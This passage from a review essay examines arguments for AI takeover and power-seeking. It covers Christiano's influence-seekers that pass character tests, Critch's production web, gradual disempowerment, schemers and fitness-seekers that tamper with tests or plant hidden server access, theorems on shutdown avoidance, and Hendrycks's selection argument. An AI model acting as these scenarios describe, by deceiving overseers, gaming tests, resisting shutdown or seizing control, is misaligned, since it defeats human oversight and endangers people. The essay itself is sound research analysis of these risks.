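Equal scores don't make influence-seekers more common, though. In the Price equation, the covariance between influence-seeking and success would be zero, so training would fail to remove these policies without favoring them. They become common only if the search finds many of them to begin with, or if they have some advantage. Christiano gives a reason to expect many. A wide variety of goals make influence useful, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. (Later theorems try to make this kind of counting precise.)

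Christiano also gave a reason for reassurance. Training modifies policies that already work, so a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to gain anything by seeking influence. But if it still understands the intended goal imperfectly at that point, seeking influence slightly more could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. He wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He found it very plausible that this would happen by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would happen almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

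Christiano warns that if developers test for good character, the test may backfire, because giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best way to get it. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 policies are honest, 90 seek influence clumsily and 10 seek it skillfully. The test catches all the clumsy ones. It also fails 5% of the honest ones, perhaps because they admit to mistakes, while the skillful ones work out what the testers want and always pass. The first round cuts the share of influence-seekers from 10% to 1.2%, so the test appears to work. But if developers refill the population with copies of the policies that passed and repeat the test, the share of skillful influence-seekers grows each time, and they are the majority after 88 rounds.

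This result depends entirely on the 5%. If honest policies always passed too, the share would stay at 1.2%. If the test caught skillful impostors even slightly more often than it failed honest policies, the impostors would gradually die out. Christiano similarly argues that efforts to suppress influence-seeking, which he calls immune systems, work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge or understanding. Once AI systems can outthink people, the suppressors will have to be AI systems as well, and training could produce influence-seekers among them too.

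Hanson's lawyers and Bostrom's outsourcers spread because people copy them more than their rivals. In Christiano's essay, selection also acts earlier, during training, and competition between companies then acts on the policies that training produces. Bostrom's remedy, a world government without rivals, therefore addresses only part of the problem, since such a government could still train an influence-seeker. Christiano notes that if AI advances fast enough, the whole process might happen inside one laboratory.

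In Christiano's argument, developers end up with the policy through selection, but the policy scores well because it uses good performance to gain influence. In the discussion that followed, he said he was more worried about influence-seeking emerging through selection within the system than about developers specifying a goal for which influence happens to be useful.

### When good behavior stops paying

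At first, influence-seeking systems would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money or an automated police force defends itself against officials trying to shut it down. Christiano expects people to understand the danger in general terms but to put off expensive precautions until they get a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

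Eventually, people might depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system would then act more to secure influence after a collapse than to keep its standing with existing institutions. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set off the collapse. A few systems would misbehave, the disruption would expose others to conditions unlike their training, and frightened people would make mistakes too. People could also lose control quietly, and military leaders might one day give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

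A reader objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would police one another. The same reader argued that the world might not recover if every national leader staged a coup at once, but that nobody expects this because the leaders have no good way to coordinate. Another reader replied that it might not take much coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power at around the same time, and AI systems might do the same if they expected humans to take back their lost influence.

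One later reviewer lost confidence in Christiano's scenario because the essay doesn't specify whether AI would have to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well the systems would have to cooperate. The criticism is fair, because Christiano explains in some detail why training might keep influence-seeking systems but says much less about why so many of them would turn on people at the same time.

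Shulman thought the essay also left out force. He noted that a writer at Vox had taken it to describe machines that become dangerous by being persuasive, without robot armies. In Shulman's view, systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so selection favors them if people create them and fail to weed them out. He argued that such systems will come into conflict with humans whenever they can gain by it, and that by then any effective army would be robotic. Christiano agreed that he had described the outcome too mildly, and said that by influence he also meant control of the military. But he expected people to lose control before AI could defeat a united humanity in open war, because AI would have easier ways to win. He also conceded that the slow decline in the first half of the essay might be brief, with a robot takeover following perhaps a year or so later. His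 median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or AI system is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be an easier way to keep one member away from the restaurant.

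In his main story, AI companies sell software that can manage a company's staff. Companies that use it make faster and better deals, and the rest fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. One of them develops software that replaces engineers as well. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

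People enjoy plentiful cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone realizes that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people can't live without them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, until nobody can survive.

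Critch then varies the details. In some versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. In the fastest version, programs that broker deals in a digital currency start building their own factories within a year. The ending stays the same because competition corrects any deviation. For example, if one company keeps its human managers, faster companies take its business. Critch therefore sees two ways to intervene. Developers could give every system a strong preference against pushing humans aside, or people could reduce the competitive pressure itself. He considers both valuable but thinks technical researchers neglect the second.

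The production web resembles Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, which Critch cites, more than it resembles Christiano's account of training. It also avoids Yudkowsky's objection that corporations have too few faithful descendants for selection to accomplish much. Companies can buy management software, so it can spread through an industry without any company having to reproduce. However, the story requires markets to punish inefficiency quickly. One reviewer doubted that they would, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers might turn against automation.

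### Could aligned AI compete for its owners?

Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that the AI systems in Critch's story don't do what their owners want. Christiano asked how the shareholders of such productive companies could end up with nothing. A company run by an aligned AI would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. Competition would force it to earn and invest, but wouldn't dictate how it used the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, the company's AI would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to secure electricity. It could also warn the board about the likely outcome.

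Christiano's 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption* had given the general form of this reply. The name comes from a proof about games like tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and they can't both win. Like Shulman's Eudaimonians, people with equally capable aligned AI could match their rivals' strategy. They needn't know yet what they ultimately want, because money or territory can serve many purposes later. If the assumption holds, people who start with 90% of the world's resources should end up with about 90% of the influence.

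Christiano was interested in how the assumption could fail. Most obviously, it would fail if people can't build aligned AI that is as capable as unaligned AI. A reader suggested that it could also fail because people can't knowingly adopt a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand, so an AI that respects its user's current wishes may lose to one that doesn't need anyone's approval.

Critch's answer to the shareholder question was similar. Meetings between the board and the AI take time, so each board tells its AI to consult it less often to keep up with other companies. All the boards wish the others would stop, but they fail to agree on a limit. He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because small shortfalls compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation assumes no error correction along the way, which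 Shulman's space probes would have.

Christiano replied that an AI that keeps the board happy while drifting from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. He also thought that preserving human values would cost too little to matter. He estimated that a person who saves 95% of their income while people on average save 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. In the simplest model, where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the share falls by only 31%.

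Critch saw a larger advantage in coordination. He cited Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, who had suggested that groups with shared values might outcompete mixed groups because they coordinate better. The parts of different societies devoted to production might then cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He argued that if American and Chinese companies both make widgets, an American company that gives its methods to Chinese companies will do worse than one that sells them. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. But ordinary profit-seeking companies would make the same bargain, so the example doesn't show an advantage for companies that value production for its own sake.

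Shulman considered what governments would do. The United States, the rest of NATO, Japan and China then accounted for roughly 40% of the world economy, and an even larger share of AI and computing. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extinction, he argued, the leaders would have the power and the motive to stop it, and would be few enough to strike a bargain. He thought that reasonably good alignment between each AI and its user would eliminate most of the risk. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

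Christiano has the better case on the story as Critch wrote it. The story says outright that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks that training tuned for productive business practices, which is a failure of alignment. But Christiano's own *What failure looks like* explains how training could produce such systems and why tests might miss them, and competition gives companies a reason to deploy them anyway. Fixing either the systems or the pressure to use them too soon would make the catastrophe much less likely.

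### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied this way of thinking to the economy, culture and the state together. They argued that people could permanently lose influence over all three through incremental progress in AI, without a sudden leap in technology or a hostile system. These institutions have served people partly because they needed people to run them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power, and their votes and purchases count for less.

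Losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to voters. Hanson had expected humans in an upload economy to live well on their investments. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* casts doubt on this, since owners rely on the state to protect their property, and the state would no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would require international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new basic research.

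This argument is partly about selection, because competition favors companies and states that replace people sooner. But people also give up influence voluntarily, by gradually handing over tasks because it is convenient.

Critics have revived Kosoy and Christiano's objection to Critch that people with aligned AI can ask it whether they are losing control and what to do about it. A defender of the paper asked who "we" would be, and imagined an AI that politely confirms the problem and says that only massive government reform would solve it. The AI declines to explain how to achieve that reform, because the advice would be illegal and overseers aligned with the government are watching, and offers mental health tips instead. The example shows that an AI can be obedient without being free to help its user. It has less force against Shulman's version of the objection, in which the users are the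 heads of government themselves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in another gradual scenario from 2025, take for granted that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Progress in AI depends on chip factories, power grids and willing investors, so unrest or a collapse in consumer spending could slow it well before people lost control. But a slowdown would probably have to be international to help much. Christiano predicted in 2019 that states that seriously slowed AI development would fall behind economically and militarily.

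### Which motives would training favor?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from late 2025, addresses how often training would produce influence-seekers, a question Christiano couldn't answer. It treats an AI's behavior as the product of many cognitive patterns, such as motives, each active in some contexts. Training strengthens a pattern if the pattern causes behavior that gets it selected. The essay sets out these causes and effects in a graph, which can be used to check whether acting on a given motive would help that motive survive training.

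Several very different motives would survive selection. A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or whatever else gets it selected. A schemer has a long-term goal and performs well to gain influence later, much like Christiano's influence-seeker. Other systems might have only a mix of motives for different situations that together happen to score well.

Suppose developers train an AI to write software that passes a set of tests. A fitness-seeker writes good code because passing brings reward, and a schemer does so because passing gets it deployed. A patchwork system does so out of habits, such as fixing whatever looks broken. All three might get the same score. Once deployed, the fitness-seeker might tamper with a test it can't pass, while the schemer might pass every test and leave itself a hidden way into the company's servers.

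This weakens the case for expecting influence-seekers in particular. They would score well, but so would the others, so we can't use the score to predict which will emerge. Much then depends on which motives training is likely to find first, for instance because they are simpler or closer to what the system had already learned. The essay concludes that such tendencies are hard to predict fully but still worth studying.

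A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference matters because nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. One participant in the discussion expected fitness-seekers to behave in deployment much as they had in training, and to want more limited things. This participant thought schemers with bad goals were the most likely to attempt a takeover, but would worry even about schemers with good goals, because they would resist correction.

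The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. A capable AI might think about its own motives and revise them, so it could end up with motives that training never selected. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that continual learning raises another problem. If an AI keeps learning after its release, selection continues, and customers and competitors can influence which motives grow stronger. Any prediction about its motives would then have to specify how long after release it applies.

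## Theorems on power-seeking by optimal agents, 2008 to 2025

Christiano expected training to find many influence-seekers because influence is useful for so many different goals. Others had made the same claim about advanced AI in general, and from the mid-2010s researchers tried to prove it.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He thought that certain drives will appear in any sufficiently advanced system, so designers have to take care to prevent the harm. In 2012 Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form: some things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives Bostrom's list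 as survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also held that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis.

Gallow points out that the convergence thesis goes from the claim that something would be useful to the claim that agents will probably pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he won't try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Most of the formal work addresses both points by assuming that an agent follows the best available plan for its goal, taking into account everything it gives up to do so. It then counts the goals for which the best plan keeps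 the agent running or keeps its options open.

### States, rewards and discounting

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) studies power-seeking by agents in Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number each time it visits the state.

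With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, and an optimal policy has the highest value. As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy depends mainly on the long-run average reward per step where the agent ends up, and hardly at all on the rewards along the way.

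Turner and colleagues fixed the states and the effects of actions, then asked what optimal policies look like as the reward function varies. In Pac-Man, for example, they ignored the usual score and asked how many possible reward functions would make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost.

### The definition of POWER

They measure how much a state lets an agent achieve with a quantity they write in capitals:

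POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting there. E averages over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

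Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its POWER is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three such states to choose from, the average is 3/4. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more POWER.

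This formula defines power as the ability to get what one wants, averaged over many possible wants. It has no term for other agents, and its result depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the agent could be rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. For a general result, Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim about most reward functions that doesn't depend on choosing a distribution.

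### What "most reward functions" means

A reward function's orbit is the set of all functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states. "Most reward functions favor action a over action b" means that in every orbit, ignoring ties, at least as many functions make a strictly better than b as make b strictly better than a.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of each orbit, in which action a cannot lose. The claim holds for every orbit, whatever reward function generated it. But a tie satisfies the definition, and each member gets one vote, however unlikely a developer would be to produce it. In a footnote to the definition, they acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others in practice.

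Their theorems require a symmetry: what the agent can do after a must contain a copy of what it can do after b. More precisely, it must be possible to pair off some states and swap their labels so that every pattern of visits available after b becomes one available after a. For discounted agents, the match has to include the timing of each visit, which few environments satisfy. For undiscounted agents, only the patterns that the agent can settle into forever have to match. (Both results also need conditions that keep the agent from reaching the same states by some third route.)

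To prove this, suppose a reward function makes b strictly better than a. After we swap the rewards of the paired states, everything good that b offered is available after a, while b offers only what its copy inside a offered before, which was worse. So a is now strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favors b has its own counterpart that favors a.

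### Shutdown against three alternatives

Suppose an undiscounted agent can shut down or go to one of three other end states, and will stay wherever it goes. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned, one to each state, in 24 ways. Shutdown is optimal only in the six assignments that give it the 4. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does best to avoid shutdown. With nine alternatives to shutdown the share would be nine tenths, and with n alternatives it is n/(n + 1).

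The 2021 theorem on its own guarantees a share smaller than three quarters. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns each of the six arrangements that favor shutdown into one that favors A, so the arrangements that favor shutdown can't be a majority. Turner and colleagues also prove that the reverse claim fails when there is more than one alternative. They left open whether having more possible swaps would guarantee a larger majority.

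The three-quarters figure also depends on the rewards being distinct. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, there are only four arrangements. The agent avoids shutdown in the one where shutdown gets the 0, and is indifferent in the other three, because shutdown is as good as any other outcome. The theorem still holds, because one arrangement makes the agent avoid shutdown and none makes it prefer shutdown, but the agent has a reason to resist in only one of the four. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, it has a reason to resist in three of the four.

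Whether an agent tends to avoid shutdown also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose rooms A, B and C all lie beyond a corridor. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares the corridor with shutdown, and if rewards are random, each is equally likely to be better. Only an agent that looks further ahead benefits from the choice of three rooms at the other end.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment with one route to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3. With independent random rewards, the first route is optimal only a third of the time, because it is usually a detour. They also conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, since agents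 lack some information in most real tasks and learned policies are rarely optimal.

### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument doesn't need optimality. Their result covers procedures that turn a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. Such a procedure is retargetable away from shutdown if rearranging the setting can change its choice from shutdown to something else. If n different rearrangements always do this, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting, then settings that lead the agent to avoid shutdown outnumber those that lead it to shut down by at least n to 1.

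This answers the question the 2021 paper left open. In the example above, shutdown's reward can be swapped with that of A, B or C. Each of the six arrangements that favor shutdown thus yields three that don't, and all 18 are different.

The theorem covers many decision procedures. One tries each option repeatedly, estimates its reward and picks the option with the highest estimate. Another ignores rewards and picks an end state at random. A procedure that always picks shutdown isn't covered. Because the theorem covers random choice, it is not about wanting power in any ordinary sense. If most of the available outcomes require avoiding shutdown, a procedure with no particular bias will usually avoid it.

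Whether an agent tends to survive also depends on whether it is choosing between actions or final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts with five possible actions. If four of them are fatal, a procedure that chooses by rewards attached to the actions will pick a fatal one in at least four arrangements of those rewards for every one in which it survives. A procedure that chooses by the final outcome will usually survive, because the game can end in many more ways if the player lives.

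They suspect that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't find its way out of the game's first room, so it can't learn to collect rewards placed elsewhere. A method that explores the whole level, such as the later Go-Explore, can learn to fetch whatever the designers reward. Their suspicion seems plausible, because developers want methods that can teach an AI any task. If it is right, the tendency would grow stronger as AI improves.

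But developers give a reward function to a training process, and the trained system need not adopt it as a goal. A footnote in the 2022 paper cites an essay in which Turner had already argued that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will try to get reward in new situations. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained systems end up with. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would instill different internal goals, as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If training instead produced much the same dispositions whatever the reward, we could infer little about trained agents from the result.

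### Trained agents in new situations

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind tried to account for training in the theorem. They assume that an agent learns some goal that fits its training, and they define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. Their example is an agent trained on the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When testers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

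Suppose the agent now faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never took it to any of the states it can reach from here, so rearranging their rewards doesn't change how well a goal fits the training. Every such rearrangement of a training-compatible goal is therefore also training-compatible, and the 2022 theorem applies. If the agent can reach n states that it can revisit indefinitely, then at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals that have a strict preference favor avoiding shutdown. With three such states, this bound is again three quarters.

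In this version the agent collects the shutdown reward once but can collect the reward of a revisited state repeatedly. The discount rate determines which states count in the proof. At γ = 0.9, a state that takes ten steps to reach, and in which the agent can then stay, is worth about 3.9 times its own reward. That state counts because swapping a high shutdown reward into it makes carrying on the better choice. A state 30 steps away is worth only about half its own reward, so it doesn't count.

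Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with its training, that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that it can't reach anything familiar from the new situation. If rewards could be negative, an agent that received a slightly negative reward at every further step would do best to shut down at once.

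The last assumption is very strong because it requires the shutdown state itself to be new to the agent. If developers had rewarded the agent for shutting down on request, the reward for shutdown would no longer be free to vary, and the proof would not hold. The theorem is most informative about agents that first encounter an off switch in surroundings unlike anything in their training, a situation developers can partly prevent.

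### Are learned goals anything like random?

Even among goals that fit the training data, some are much easier to learn than others. The philosopher David Thorstad criticized this line of work in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* and developed his criticism further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In the later paper, he imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If blackmail and murder are added as options, more rearrangements of his values favor crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Likewise, an agent that prefers shutdown to harming people needn't be lucky to have that preference, even if most rearrangements of its values would reverse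 it.

Turner and colleagues had granted part of this in 2021, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we do have information about which ones to expect. They replied that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Krakovna and Kramar's version is a better reply because it excludes every goal that conflicts with the training. But it treats the remaining goals as equally likely, and Thorstad's objection applies to those too. A person who has never seen a particular crime still applies attitudes learned elsewhere. Experiments are needed to find out how far AI systems do the same, because the proof assumes that rewards learned in familiar states give no information about rewards in new ones.

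Thorstad expects systems trained on large amounts of human text to generalize fairly well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of what an AI agent would do if it weren't asked so directly.

Tarsney, who defends a version of the convergence thesis, uses random goals to represent our ignorance of what an AI's goals will be, not to predict that real goals will be random or close to it. His results therefore describe a default that developers have to overcome, and the danger depends on how sure they can be that they have overcome it.

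### What counts as one outcome?

One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorem can also predict harmless behavior. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there.

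Suppose the worked example had nine forms of shutdown instead of one, with A, B and C unchanged. The highest of the twelve distinct rewards would then fall on a form of shutdown in three quarters of the arrangements.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two options. They can accept the conclusion, in which case building a Dreamland would solve the problem. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them about equally. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but defenders who give it must drop the assumption that made shutdown look unlikely, which is that each state's reward can vary independently.

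An example in the 2022 paper shows how much this matters. If every possible final screen of *Montezuma's Revenge* has its own reward, leaving the first room is better under an enormous majority of reward functions, because far more screens lie outside it. If the reward depends only on which items the player has collected, Turner and Tadepalli's argument shows only that leaving does at least as well as staying. The size of the majority thus depends on how finely an agent's goals distinguish between outcomes, which can't be determined from the structure of the environment alone.

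### How strong is the bias?

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has random desires. She may care about how things come about as well as how they end. For instance, if she most wants to calculate digits of pi, she might not want to take time off to turn humanity into computers. Gallow assumes that no possible history of the world is more likely than any other to satisfy her, and that her desires about one history are independent of her desires about the others.

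In any single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being her choice. Gallow does find that Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later.

The second and third biases have a similar cause. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and choose freely between a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. Keeping them gives her the better of two histories, while changing them gives her only one. If each of the three histories is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. By contrast, Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

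Sia can prefer more choices and still risk her life. In Gallow's example, she can safely end the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and if she survives, she chooses again. If the game allows up to ten rounds, ten of her eleven possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so other things being equal, she will probably play. Gallow also stresses that one action can be more likely than another without being likely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

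Tarsney looks for a kind of power that predicts choices more reliably. He describes each position by the lotteries it makes available to an agent, meaning the sets of probabilities the agent could give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first also lets the agent improve on the second in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept some risk to reach it. Real choices are rarely this clear, because most close off some possibilities while opening others.

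He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. With four possible outcomes, for example, one position might let an agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes prefers the first position, because its chance of success is 1 there and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of success is 1/2 there and 1/3 in the first. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices.

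### From keeping options open to taking over

Even an agent with a strong preference for power might stop well short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He objects that the 2021 theorem mainly supports a different claim, that an agent already set on doing so would resist shutdown. An agent with more POWER is better able to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

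One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the outcome without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it. Tarsney leaves the question of when agents with unknown goals would seek to disempower others to future work.

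Tarsney's results are more predictive if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That position is better than almost any alternative for almost any goal, so the difficulty of ranking intermediate positions matters much less. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The agent might still decline to seek power if it already expected to do very well, or if the drawbacks of trying were too great. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what any agent will do in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and none of them can hope to control everything.

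## Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection favors AIs

Tarsney doubted that we can learn much from instrumental convergence about a world with many powerful agents. Hendrycks expects such a world. He thinks one AI is unlikely to suddenly leap ahead of everything else. Instead, he expects many developers to release many agents, and companies, governments and individuals to choose among them, as they do now. In his 2023 paper, he considers what kind of agent will spread under those conditions.

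The argument has two premises. One is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition will weaken people's efforts to make AI safe. The other is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and have little interest in human values. A developer who builds an altruistic agent doesn't refute this conclusion, because another developer's less altruistic agent may outcompete it and become more influential.

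"Probably" is stronger than the premises justify. If there is a 50% chance that selection will dominate, and an 80% chance that it will then produce selfish agents, this argument supports a probability of only 40%. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks drops the qualification and claims that advanced AIs will be selfish.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. For an AI, that information includes its code and whatever other developers or AIs copy from it. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's feelings or intentions. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. Just as the fluke does this without intending harm, an AI that takes over a task and leaves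 someone jobless has behaved selfishly even if it has no concept of a human. AIs that help one another but not humans also count as selfish.

This definition is broad enough to cover a power loom that put weavers out of work, which makes the second premise easier to accept but also less alarming. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a summary on the website of Hendrycks's later textbook, explains that organisms may help their relatives but that selection on information has no similar mechanism, so it tends to produce selfishness. That conclusion is close to true by definition, since any information that has become common must have spread. It is bad for people only if the information spreads by harming them, and an AI can also spread by serving them well.

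Hendrycks's list of traits likely to spread begins with being useful. The others are more worrying: seeming more useful than one is, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence and resources. But he adds in an appendix that selfishness doesn't always involve self-preservation or gaining influence and resources. An agent may leave more copies by spending resources on offspring than by hoarding them, and it may sacrifice itself to save others like it, as Shulman's emulations would.

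### Lewontin's conditions in the AI industry

Hendrycks checks each of Lewontin's conditions against the way people develop AI. He expects variation because an army, a company and a person looking for an assistant all want different things from AI. Several agents can also work in parallel, and varied groups tend to make better predictions than a single system. He rejects the objection that AIs would then want humans in the group for variety, comparing this to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which doesn't make the jury more accurate.

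Hendrycks thinks AI also easily meets the condition of inheritance, which he says requires only some similarity between one generation and the next. Developers copy and modify existing systems and imitate those of their rivals. Even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before.

The appendix sets a stricter condition, which Hendrycks takes from Godfrey-Smith. Differences in a trait must persist "without developmental bias", meaning that descendants must not systematically differ from their ancestors in one direction. Developers can create such a bias, for example by training every new model to be more honest than the last, and this may offset any selection against honesty. The appendix lists sufficient conditions, so selection could still outweigh the bias if one of them fails, but the conditions would no longer guarantee it.

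Some AIs will also spread faster than others, and Hendrycks argues that the faster-spreading ones won't always be the safest. People train AI by rewarding answers they believe to be true, so a system that knows more than they do can earn rewards by telling them what they expect to hear.

Hendrycks also argues from history. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was stronger and could master other games, but nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers hadn't predicted, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that competition favors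 deception or a desire for power, because AlphaZero replaced programs like Deep Blue by playing better.

### "Don't get caught breaking the law"

The paper's clearest mechanism starts with the instructions that companies give their agents. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught only if the profits exceed the fines. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones, which it may seldom use, but it does better when breaking the law is profitable.

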